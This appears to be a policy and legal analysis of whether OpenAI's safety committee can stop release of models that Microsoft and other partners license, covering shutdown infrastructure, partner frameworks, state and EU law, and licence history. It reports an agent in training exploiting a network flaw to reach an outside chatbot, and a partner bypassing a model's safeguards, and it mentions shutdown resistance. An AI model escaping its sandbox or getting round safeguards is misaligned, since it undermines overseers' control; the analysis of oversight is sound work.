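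With hosted access, the model runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer can stop it there. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a system called Control Room that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that research needed the system most, because the infrastructure that serves outside customers was more centralised and already had ways to take models down. If so, OpenAI should be able to end hosted access quickly once it decides to.

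Deciding can take much longer. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent in training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors caught it within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for two and a half hours. This was a research job with no paying customers, and executives would probably hesitate longer over a service that businesses depended on. A committee of part-time directors might need a day just to meet.

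A developer that has handed over the weights still has some leverage, because the partner will want the next model. Microsoft would have good reason to withdraw a dangerous model if its licence let OpenAI respond to a refusal by withholding a better one. This threat is least useful when a partner doubts the danger and is earning a great deal from the model it already has. OpenAI would have firmer control if it hosted the model itself, but Microsoft would then have to give up the separation from OpenAI's services that it advertises to Azure customers.

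## The view that the company that deploys a model should answer for its safety

OpenAI can refuse Microsoft its next model, but it has much less control over a model that Microsoft already runs. One response is to require any company that offers a model to customers to review it independently and keep it off the market if the risks are too high, whatever the developer's committee decided. The SSC's veto would then not need to bind Microsoft, because Microsoft would have to judge the risks itself.

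There is a good practical case for making the deploying company answer for safety, because it chooses the filters, the tools the model can use and the customers who get it. It can also watch for misuse. Microsoft, for example, is probably much better placed than OpenAI to notice an Azure customer planning an attack. Similarly, European product liability law makes a company that puts its brand on goods made by someone else liable for defects as though it had made them. A legal duty would also not come from the contract, so it would hold however badly the developer had negotiated its licence.

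A partner's duty to answer for the safety of the models it deploys can replace a veto only if its review covers models made by other companies and someone there can refuse a release. Partners' published policies usually give someone that power, but the reviews they describe rarely cover other companies' models.

### What the partners' own frameworks cover

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (last revised in February 2026, and separate from OpenAI's document of the same name) covers five dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, escape from human control, and large-scale manipulation of people. Microsoft first runs benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft assesses it more deeply, trying to draw out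 everything it can do, and rates it from low to critical. (Microsoft has not yet set levels for escape from human control or manipulation.) Microsoft can deploy a model rated low or medium, but it must add safeguards to one rated high or critical until a new assessment lowers the rating.

The executives in charge of Microsoft's AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. They can reject a recommendation to deploy, and Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. The framework mentions internal audit and board oversight, but it does not give a board committee a veto over the executives' decision like the one the SSC has at OpenAI.

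Microsoft's framework probably does not require it to assess an OpenAI model that it sells as delivered, though the text is unclear. Microsoft runs the first assessment on "any model that is in scope" for frontier requirements under laws such as the EU AI Act, and read literally that would include GPT-6 Astra. But the framework describes its subject as Microsoft's own most advanced models. It expressly includes third-party models only when Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned them, using more than a third of the computing power that went into the base model. That rule would add little if Microsoft already assessed every frontier model it sold.

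Fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a finished model, rarely takes close to a third of the computing power used to train the original. Developers measure training in arithmetic operations. If OpenAI used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model, Microsoft would have to use more than 10²⁶ to adapt it before the rule applied, which would be an enormous training run in its own right. If Microsoft did not know how much computing power OpenAI had used, the threshold would be a third of 10²⁵ operations, about 30 times lower. That is a sensible precaution, but Microsoft has OpenAI's weights and code and could probably make a fair estimate.

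Microsoft has a broader governance programme for all the AI it develops and deploys. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* report to the OECD, Microsoft writes that models and systems receive "relevant evaluation" and that it then reduces the overall risk to an appropriate level. A Microsoft product built on an OpenAI model should therefore get some review. But what counts as relevant depends on the product, and the extra steps for the most dangerous capabilities are part of the frontier framework.

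Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, did not fill this gap either. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft is for the company's in-house models and would bar them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that it runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide development from 2027. Because the code covers how Microsoft's own models behave, it has no direct bearing on whether Microsoft should sell another company's models.

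Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is clearer about its scope, which is frontier models "developed by Amazon". In a separate report to the OECD, Amazon linked the framework to its Nova models. The policy is fairly strict for these models. If tests show that a Nova model could guide a non-expert through making and using a biological weapon, for example, Amazon will not deploy it without adequate safeguards. The evaluators report to the head of the development team, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, and senior leaders make a "go/no-go decision". But Amazon does not promise in the framework to apply these rules to OpenAI's models on Bedrock. A Bedrock customer could therefore choose a model that is more powerful than Nova but that Amazon did not have to test for dangerous capabilities.

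Google's position is similar, since its cloud business sells Anthropic's Claude alongside Google's own Gemini models. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a corporate governance body to accept the written case for a model's safety before general release if the model has reached a specified danger level. That process is for Google's models, and the framework does not set out an equivalent approval for Claude.

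These companies have accepted that they should sometimes refuse to deploy a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares a dozen of these policies, including Microsoft's and Amazon's. One of the components it compares is the conditions for halting a deployment. But the companies have accepted this mainly for models they trained themselves, and the deploying company's review matters most when another company trained the model.

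### Licensees under European, Californian and New York law

A legislature could require the review that these frameworks leave out. Suppose a licensee receives the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The licensee fine-tunes the model on legal documents with 10²⁴ operations, which is a third of one percent of the original training compute. It then sells an assistant for lawyers under its own brand in Germany, California and New York.

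Three laws could apply: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 on frontier AI, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The New York State Senate lists the RAISE Act as taking effect on 1 January 2027. The terms of the three laws differ in ways that matter to a licensee.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties for the model | The "provider", which develops the model or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name | The "frontier developer", which trained or began training a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | The "frontier developer", which trained the model |
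| What counts as release | First making the model available on the European market | Making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it | Much the same as in California |
| Affiliate | No definition | A company that controls the developer, is under its control, or has the same controller | The same as in California |

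The EU AI Act uses "deployer" differently, to mean a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its work. In the example, a law firm that subscribes to the assistant is a deployer, but the licensee that sells it is not.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations ordinarily has to evaluate it, reduce any "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify how much a licensee must change a model to become the provider of a new one. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original, the same fraction that Microsoft later adopted. The licensee in the example would need more than 10²⁶ operations and has used a hundredth of that. The original developer therefore remains responsible for the model. The new brand does not change this, because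 the licensee neither developed the model nor had it developed.

The licensee becomes the provider of the finished assistant, which is an AI system. It has to tell users they are dealing with a machine, and it faces stricter rules if it intends the product for a high-risk purpose, such as helping judges interpret the law. But it does not have to test whether its fine-tuning has made the model more likely to help with a weapon. This omission is serious because a small amount of further training can weaken a model's refusals.

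Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded a model from the European market and another company builds it into a product and sells it there anyway, that company is treated as the model's provider. A licensee that sold a model halted by a safety veto could then become responsible for evaluating it. But the developer would have to make the exclusion unmistakable, and a committee's private refusal would probably not be enough if the licence still allowed European sales. The guidelines are also only the Commission's interpretation, which a court could reject.

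SB 53 imposes no duty on the licensee in the example, whatever brand the model carries. A frontier developer is a person who has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power, so the better reading is that the licensee counts only its own 10²⁴ operations. One could argue that it also inherits the 3 × 10²⁶ operations of the original training, since the law counts fine-tuning of an earlier model towards the total.

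The law is stricter about the developer's delivery of the weights. Giving them to a licensee to build a product would ordinarily count as deploying the model, and the developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. A developer that sends weights in February for a launch in May might therefore have to publish its report in February. It could argue that the partner was still helping to develop or evaluate the model, which would be more convincing if the partner was testing the model than if it was building a search engine around it.

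The position is less certain for a licensee that has trained its own frontier model. It is already a frontier developer, and SB 53's reporting duty is worded broadly enough to include a substantially modified version of another company's model. But requiring a licensee to publish a report is much weaker than requiring it to withhold the model if the report is alarming.

The definition of an affiliate does little to extend these duties. California places heavier obligations on large frontier developers, which are those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, together with their affiliates. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a group from avoiding the threshold by keeping its developer in a small subsidiary, but it does not require every affiliate to review the model. Microsoft probably isn't an affiliate of OpenAI anyway, since it does not control the Group.

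New York's law has almost the same result. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that a 2026 amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The definition of an affiliate in the New York State Senate's text of the amendment also follows California's. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state but defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained one. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the Act does not regulate deployers as a separate class. The company selling the legal assistant therefore has no duty to assess the model in New York either.

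The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) adds a registration requirement, under which a large frontier developer needs a current disclosure statement on file before it can "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state. If Microsoft has trained a frontier model of its own, the word "operate" could extend the requirement to an OpenAI model that it runs. The developer must also renew the statement when ownership of the model changes, so selling a model outright would require a renewal but licensing it would not. A buyer that had never trained a frontier model might not be a frontier developer.

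The gaps in the law and in the companies' policies are connected. Microsoft records in its framework's change log that it aligned the framework's scope with the regulations and added a definition of substantial fine-tuning. Without a law requiring every company that sells a frontier model to assess it, partners do so only voluntarily. If legislators passed one, Microsoft would presumably widen its framework to match.

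### The White House accord

The most prominent voluntary commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that neither company signed.

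Neither seems to have joined since. On 3 December officials met the signatories to discuss how they would carry out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's list as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The two cloud companies that sell OpenAI's models are therefore outside an agreement that OpenAI has signed.

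Each signatory promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. After the December meeting, the White House said the companies would hire auditors and form their internal teams by the end of the year, and would aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. The committees are to receive reports and make sure the company fixes any problems, a role that falls short of a power to halt a release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary.

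Signing the accord might not have changed much for Microsoft and Amazon as sellers of OpenAI's models. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, under the accord "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A cloud company could satisfy that wording by auditing only the models it trained and leaving OpenAI to audit its own.

### When two companies review the same model

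The main worry about giving each company its own duty is that the companies may rely on each other. OpenAI might test a model's weights and assume that its partner will install good filters, while the partner assumes that ordinary filters are enough because the model passed OpenAI's review. Microsoft's framework shows how this could easily happen. Microsoft tells companies that build on its models about the remaining risks and expects them to do further evaluation. But when Microsoft builds on another company's model, the framework requires a frontier assessment only after very heavy fine-tuning. If every company wrote its policy this way, each developer would expect the companies building on its models to run tests they had not promised to run.

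Reviewers can also reach different conclusions from the same results. Microsoft's assessors consider how much a model adds to the tools already available, including models that anyone can download. Amazon likewise asks whether a Nova model offers material help beyond what is already public. This is reasonable, but it means a partner could accept a risk the developer had refused, just because a competitor had since released something similar. The companies also set different thresholds. For cyberattacks, Amazon's threshold concerns help for a moderately skilled person, whereas OpenAI's critical level concerns a model that can carry out attacks largely on its own.

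A partner's review makes the public safer when it is required in addition to the developer's approval, but not when the partner can use it to override the developer's refusal. Suppose each company mistakenly approves a dangerous model one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent. If both companies must approve the model, it is released one time in a hundred. If either can release it alone, it is released 19 times in a hundred, nearly twice as often as with a single reviewer.

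A partner that mostly reads the developer's own test results will tend to miss whatever the developer missed, so requiring both approvals would help less than it would if their mistakes were independent. A partner that runs its own tests is a much better check, and in June 2026 Amazon showed that it could find something the developer had not dealt with.

Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's newest models, and Amazon reported it to the US government, according to 9to5Google's *Claude Fable 5 is making a dramatic return with ‘extraordinarily strong’ safeguards*. On 12 June the government put export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after the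 government lifted the controls, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts.

Amy Herzog, head of security at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wrote in its *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's testers had worked with Anthropic to improve the model's protections before it returned to Bedrock. When the new safeguards detect a dangerous request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Amazon had good commercial reasons to keep quiet, since it sells Claude and is a major investor in Anthropic. The episode is therefore decent evidence that a partner will sometimes look for faults in a model it profits from, even when its own published framework does not require it.

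Accounts differ on how serious the fault was. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that the method was relatively simple, also worked on other models and did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. A second reviewer can raise false alarms as well as catch real dangers, and in this case customers lost access to two models for more than two weeks.

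The government's order took Fable 5 off the market, not a refusal by Amazon to sell it. Anthropic had also approved Fable 5 before Amazon found the fault, so Amazon was adding a check to a release the developer wanted. If OpenAI's committee halted a model that Microsoft could still sell, Microsoft's review would be the only one left. Microsoft's executives would decide whether to sell the model, knowing that OpenAI was not selling it.

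## What Microsoft's licence lets it do with OpenAI's models

Microsoft could lawfully sell a model that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had halted only if its licence covered that model. The published terms give Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 and do not mention the committee. But neither company has said that Microsoft is entitled to a model OpenAI never released, and changes the companies reportedly made in April 2026 weaken the case that it is.

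Outsiders know the licence mainly from announcements, from testimony and exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*, and from reporting that relies partly on unnamed sources. The announcements are summaries for customers and investors, so the contract may contain conditions they leave out.

### The licence from 2019 to 2023

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest a second billion. In return it received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. OpenAI wrote at the time that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", as quoted in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). AGI is artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans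 at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, has nearly the same definition, according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The companies have changed the terms several times since, so the contract is a poor guide to Microsoft's present rights.

In 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Musk complained in public, and Altman defended the deal to him in a text message published in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI "gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products" and could still release its work itself. So Microsoft was already getting the model, not just access to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI needed to reserve its own right to sell because an exclusive licence often prevents the owner from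 selling too.

Microsoft's access grew with its further investments in 2021 and 2023. At the trial, Musk's lawyers questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about what the company had obtained. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that Microsoft received the licence, OpenAI's "know-how" and the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI. In future it can place one for every ten people who work there. If Microsoft uses that right, OpenAI could hardly finish a powerful model without Microsoft finding out.

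Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI and wanted to be sure of access to the results, GeekWire reports. During the crisis over Altman's dismissal in November 2023, he told a magazine, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," according to The American Bazaar. He later testified that he had been trying to reassure customers that they could count on Microsoft. Even so, he evidently thought Microsoft had bought the means to keep going if OpenAI ran into trouble.

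He also testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account in Redmondmag (2026). A licensee without control cannot make OpenAI launch a model, but it doesn't need control to use a copy it already has.

As an investor, Microsoft could block "Major Decisions" such as a merger, a change in the company's structure or a distribution to the partners, according to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 that GeekWire found among the court documents. Piedmont Exedra describes a right to participate in major decisions that affected Microsoft's commercialisation of the technology, which sounds wide enough to include withholding a model. But the memo's examples all concern corporate or financial matters, and it is unclear how much of the right remained after OpenAI restructured in 2025.

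### The AGI clause

Under the AGI clause, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's most advanced technology would end when OpenAI reached AGI. Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare that this had happened, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The board could therefore take a model away from OpenAI's largest investor based on its judgement of what the model could do. The companies have announced nothing since that comes as close to a veto that binds Microsoft.

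Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would have lost after a declaration of AGI. Piedmont Exedra reports that the early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI. Together with OpenAI's 2019 promise to license "pre-AGI" technologies, this suggests that Microsoft would have been denied the newest model but kept the older ones, and that its existing products would not have been affected. Willison describes a wider loss, saying that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void.

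The clause would have been a clumsy safety measure under either version, because it depended on how capable a model was rather than how dangerous it was. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but couldn't do most office work would not have counted as AGI. The companies then made the clause harder to use. Willison cites a report by The Information that, under their 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it developed systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. To use the clause to keep a dangerous model from Microsoft, OpenAI's board would have had to argue that the model could generate that much profit.

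### The terms of October 2025

In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had rights to use OpenAI's models and infrastructure in products such as its Copilot assistant, under a contract that ran through 2030. OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure later that year, and the companies signed a new agreement as part of the deal.

The agreement OpenAI announced on 28 October extended Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032. Those rights now included models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but Microsoft would keep its rights to the models, so OpenAI's board could no longer cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI.

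Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research were separate and would end sooner. The companies defined research as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, and Microsoft's rights to it would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The definition excluded model architecture, model weights, the code for running and fine-tuning models, and data-centre hardware and software, and Microsoft kept its rights to all of these. It could therefore expect to go on running OpenAI's models for some time after its rights to the methods used to develop them had ended.

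The companies' definition of research included "models intended for internal deployment or research only", which is hard to reconcile with their exclusion of weights, because a model consists largely of weights. Lockwood, an outside reader who summarised the announcement, also found the division between research and other property unclear. The companies probably meant to count models OpenAI built only for its own use as research results, and to treat the weights of models built for sale as commercial property. If so, in October 2025 Microsoft had some right even to models that OpenAI never planned to release, though the announcement did not specify what Microsoft could do with them.

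The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue its own AGI, alone or with partners, which The Decoder reports it had previously been unable to do until 2030. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, "compute thresholds" would apply to the models. The Decoder calls these thresholds strict, but the companies described them as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the day, which would have left Microsoft plenty of room to train larger models. The companies gave no figure and did not explain what would happen if a model exceeded a threshold.

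These limits matter for a safety veto because Microsoft could benefit from a halted model without selling it. It could train its own model on the halted model's answers, a technique called distillation, and some of the dangerous ability might carry over. The announcement set no limit on this beyond the thresholds, which applied only to work on AGI.

### The amendment of April 2026

As late as February 2026, the companies confirmed in a joint statement that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive and that the process for determining AGI was the same (OpenAI, 2026). Customers could reach OpenAI's models through an arrangement with Amazon, but any "stateless" requests, in which the server keeps nothing from earlier requests, would still run on Azure.

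The companies gave up most of this on 27 April. Microsoft announced that its licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is now non-exclusive, and that OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud. OpenAI's products are to launch on Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. OpenAI can now grant other companies licences as broad as Microsoft's, and if it does, its committee will have more licensees to consider.

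Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from the models. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position who called the result "royalty-free access". If Microsoft sold a model that OpenAI had halted, it would apparently keep all the proceeds.

The announcement did not mention the AGI clause. Willison concluded that the clause was dead because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Foley (2026) interpreted the wording the same way in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. That wording is weak evidence by itself because it concerns only the payments. The Financial Times provided more persuasive evidence, reporting that the companies had scrapped the clause and quoting a source close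 to Microsoft as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

The newspaper also said the clause could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology. Under the published terms, this had not been true of the models since October 2025. By April, a finding of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, revenue share and research rights. *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) gives a more accurate sequence, in which Microsoft secured its rights to post-AGI models in October, and the expert panel and the remaining conditions were removed in April.

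OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had also set up a process, not mentioned in the announcement, to wind down transfers of "frontier research IP", except for what Microsoft needs to commercialise. If models for internal use still count as research, OpenAI will ordinarily stop sending them to Microsoft. OpenAI did not give an end date, and winding down transfers would not by itself oblige Microsoft to return anything it already had.

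The report also differs from the companies' announcement in saying that Microsoft will keep a non-exclusive licence after 2032. The companies mention only a licence "through 2032". The newspaper may have misreported the announcement, or its sources may have described an unpublished term, perhaps one that lets Microsoft keep running models it received before the deadline. Such a term would matter because a model delivered in 2031 could still be useful and dangerous in 2033.

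### What the published terms leave open

The companies have not explained whether "models" includes unreleased models. Under the older contracts, Microsoft received GPT-4 months before its release, which suggests that it can. But OpenAI was then preparing to launch GPT-4, so the early delivery doesn't establish a right to a model that OpenAI has decided not to release.

Microsoft and OpenAI also have not published when OpenAI must deliver a model's weights. Microsoft would need a working copy of a model by launch day to offer it on Azure first. The contract might require delivery when training ends, when OpenAI sets a launch date, or when Microsoft asks.

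The guardrail phrase is vague. In the October sentence, it most naturally applies only to models made after AGI, so the licence might not have required guardrails for a dangerous model that fell short of AGI. It is also unclear who decides which guardrails are appropriate. It could be OpenAI, Microsoft, both together, or a court if they disagree. The expert panel's only announced job was to verify AGI.

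The April announcement does not include the phrase about guardrails, which may or may not still apply. An amendment normally leaves in place whatever it does not change. The October terms also excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights, and nobody has suggested that Microsoft gained rights to it because the April announcement did not mention it. But the guardrails were for models made after AGI, and if the contract no longer provides for anyone to determine that AGI has arrived, it is hard to tell when they would be required. The companies may have replaced the phrase with a general safety condition, but if they left it unchanged, it probably has little force.

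No published term lets the SSC suspend any of Microsoft's rights. The companies announced the October licence one day after OpenAI signed the California memorandum, so OpenAI's negotiators must have known about the committee's power to halt releases. They had the opportunity to make the licence subject to it. They may have done so in the unpublished text, but OpenAI would then have had good reason to tell the attorney general and the public.

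### If OpenAI withholds a finished model

Suppose OpenAI finishes training a model in January and plans to sell it in the spring. In March the SSC blocks the release because the model can break into well-protected computer systems on its own. Microsoft believes its own filters would make the model safe and wants to put it in Copilot. Microsoft's position would probably be much the same if managers had shelved the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

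| Reading of the licence | If Microsoft already has the weights | If only OpenAI has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| "Models" means every model that OpenAI finishes | Microsoft can use the model | Microsoft can demand the weights, and OpenAI breaks the contract by refusing |
| "Models" means only models that OpenAI has released | Microsoft exceeds its licence if it uses the model | Microsoft has no claim |
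| A model that OpenAI withholds counts as research | Microsoft may be able to study the model, but its right to sell it is doubtful | OpenAI can probably refuse, given the reported wind-down |
| Microsoft needs appropriate guardrails | Microsoft can use the model once whoever judges the guardrails accepts them | Microsoft can demand the weights on the same condition |
| A refusal by the SSC suspends the licence | Microsoft has to wait | Microsoft has to wait |

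Microsoft's best argument for the broadest reading is the purpose of the deal. It invested $13 billion and depended on OpenAI for technology it might otherwise have developed itself. Microsoft could argue that it would hardly have agreed to let OpenAI avoid the licence just by not launching a model. OpenAI could then keep its best model for its own engineers, use it to build products that compete with Microsoft's, and give Microsoft only its other models.

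OpenAI could answer that the licence exists to let Microsoft sell what OpenAI sells. In January 2025, Microsoft described the licence as giving it rights for use in its products, so that customers had "access to the best model", which a customer would ordinarily take to mean the best model on the market. This is a fair reading of the announcement, but a court would start from the contract, which may well define "models" in a way that settles the question.

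The research reading depends on the word "intended". In January OpenAI intended to sell the model, but by April it intended to use it only internally, if at all. If the original intention counts, the SSC's refusal makes no difference to Microsoft's rights. If the later intention counts, OpenAI can remove a model from the commercial licence by deciding not to sell it, and the committee's veto would affect Microsoft even though it never agreed to obey the committee. Microsoft's lawyers would have had good reason to resist such a term, because OpenAI could use it for commercial advantage as easily as for safety.

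Even then, the research reading would have helped OpenAI little before April 2026, since Microsoft had rights to research as well. The wind-down of those rights changes that. Microsoft might argue that the exception applies, because it can't commercialise a model it hasn't received. But that argument would let Microsoft claim any research it wanted to sell, leaving nothing to wind down. OpenAI could more plausibly argue that the exception covers only what Microsoft needs for models already on sale.

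If the guardrail condition applies, the result depends on who decides whether the guardrails are adequate. If OpenAI decides, it would in practice have a veto, because it could find that no available guardrail was good enough. If Microsoft decides, its own executives could approve the guardrails. If the standard is neutral, a court or an arbitrator would have to compare the SSC's findings with Microsoft's tests, and the companies might argue for months over whether Microsoft could use the model in the meantime.

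Which company has to go to court also depends on who has the weights. If OpenAI has never delivered them, Microsoft must sue, and a judge might order OpenAI to pay damages but not to hand over a dangerous model, in which case the veto would hold. OpenAI would not take such a lawsuit lightly. In a document for prospective investors, which CNBC obtained and Zawya summarised, it listed its close ties with Microsoft as a business risk and wrote that Microsoft was responsible for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute".

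If Microsoft already has the weights, OpenAI is the one that must sue. It would have to persuade a judge before the launch that the licence does not cover the model. If Microsoft wanted the model only for its own engineers, OpenAI might not know that it needed to sue. Internal use is also the use Microsoft could most easily defend if the model counted as research.

On the public evidence, OpenAI has the better case for refusing to deliver a model it has decided not to release, particularly since the wind-down. But if OpenAI has already sent Microsoft the weights as a routine part of preparing a launch, Microsoft has the better case, because OpenAI would need a term that allowed it to withdraw its permission, and neither company has announced one.

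## Whether a committee's authority covers subsidiaries, joint ventures and the signing of licences

Microsoft's licence would matter less if the Safety and Security Committee could have stopped OpenAI from signing it. It is unclear whether the committee has that power, because the public documents are much clearer about its authority over OpenAI's companies than over OpenAI's contracts. The committee can probably stop a release by any company that OpenAI controls. It probably cannot give orders to a joint venture that OpenAI only half owns, and it has no authority over an independent licensee. Its influence over joint ventures and licensees therefore depends almost entirely on what it can make OpenAI Group do before the model is handed over.

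### The wording of the two agreements

The fullest public description of the SSC's authority is in OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General. Paragraph 9 quotes a written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. Under the consent, the SSC oversees and reviews how "the Corporation and its controlled affiliates" handle safety and security when they develop and deploy models. "The Corporation" is presumably the nonprofit, since its board wrote the consent. The same paragraph provides for a contract that will give the committee the right to approve "PBC actions relating to safety and security", where the PBC is OpenAI Group. Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee's authority includes "halting the release of models or AI systems".

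The committee can oversee and review every controlled affiliate, but reviewing a company's practices is weaker than being able to stop it. The committee can stop an action by withholding approval, but read literally, its approval right covers only the Group's own actions. Paragraph 11 does not specify whose releases the committee can halt. OpenAI could argue that it means only the Group's, but the better reading includes releases by any company OpenAI controls, because otherwise the Group could obey the committee and then have a subsidiary launch the model.

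The memorandum does not define "controlled". The word can hardly require owning most of the shares, since the Foundation held only 26 percent of the Group when the restructuring closed and controls it through Class N shares, which let it appoint the directors. A sensible test would be who can choose a company's directors or otherwise direct what it does. Control of this kind is not diluted through a chain of companies. If the Group owned 60 percent of a subsidiary, the Foundation would still control the subsidiary, even though its economic interest would be just under 16 percent (26 percent of 60 percent).

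The Delaware Department of Justice used almost the same words about controlled affiliates and halting releases when it announced its own agreement with OpenAI. The announcement leaves out the approval contract, but Not For Private Gain cites paragraph 7 of Delaware's formal statement for the same right.

On safety and security issues, the Group's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and not shareholders' profits. California applies this rule to issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", and Delaware's broader wording adds "and its technology". A model running on Microsoft's computers may not be part of the OpenAI enterprise, but it is OpenAI's technology, so under Delaware's wording the directors would have to disregard profit when they considered whether a licensee could run a model safely. But Delaware's phrase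 comes from a press release, and the rule governs the Group's directors, not the licensee's.

The newsletter Obsolete obtained and published the Group's charter, which contains some of these protections. The 2024 consent and the approval contract, which would establish how far the committee's authority extends, remain unpublished. Under California's memorandum, the approval right should be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", which does little to clarify its scope for anyone who does not know what that practice was. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) concluded that the committee's powers appeared broad but were "either under-defined or further defined in nonpublic documents".

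In September 2026 the campaign asked OpenAI to release the consent, disclose the contract's language on safety and security, and confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not provide the missing information. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it did not reflect the division between the nonprofit and the Group.

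California's attorney general should know more than the public does, because OpenAI agreed to promptly give his office the approval contract and any material amendment, and to warn it before materially changing the committee's authority. On 16 November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attorney general alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

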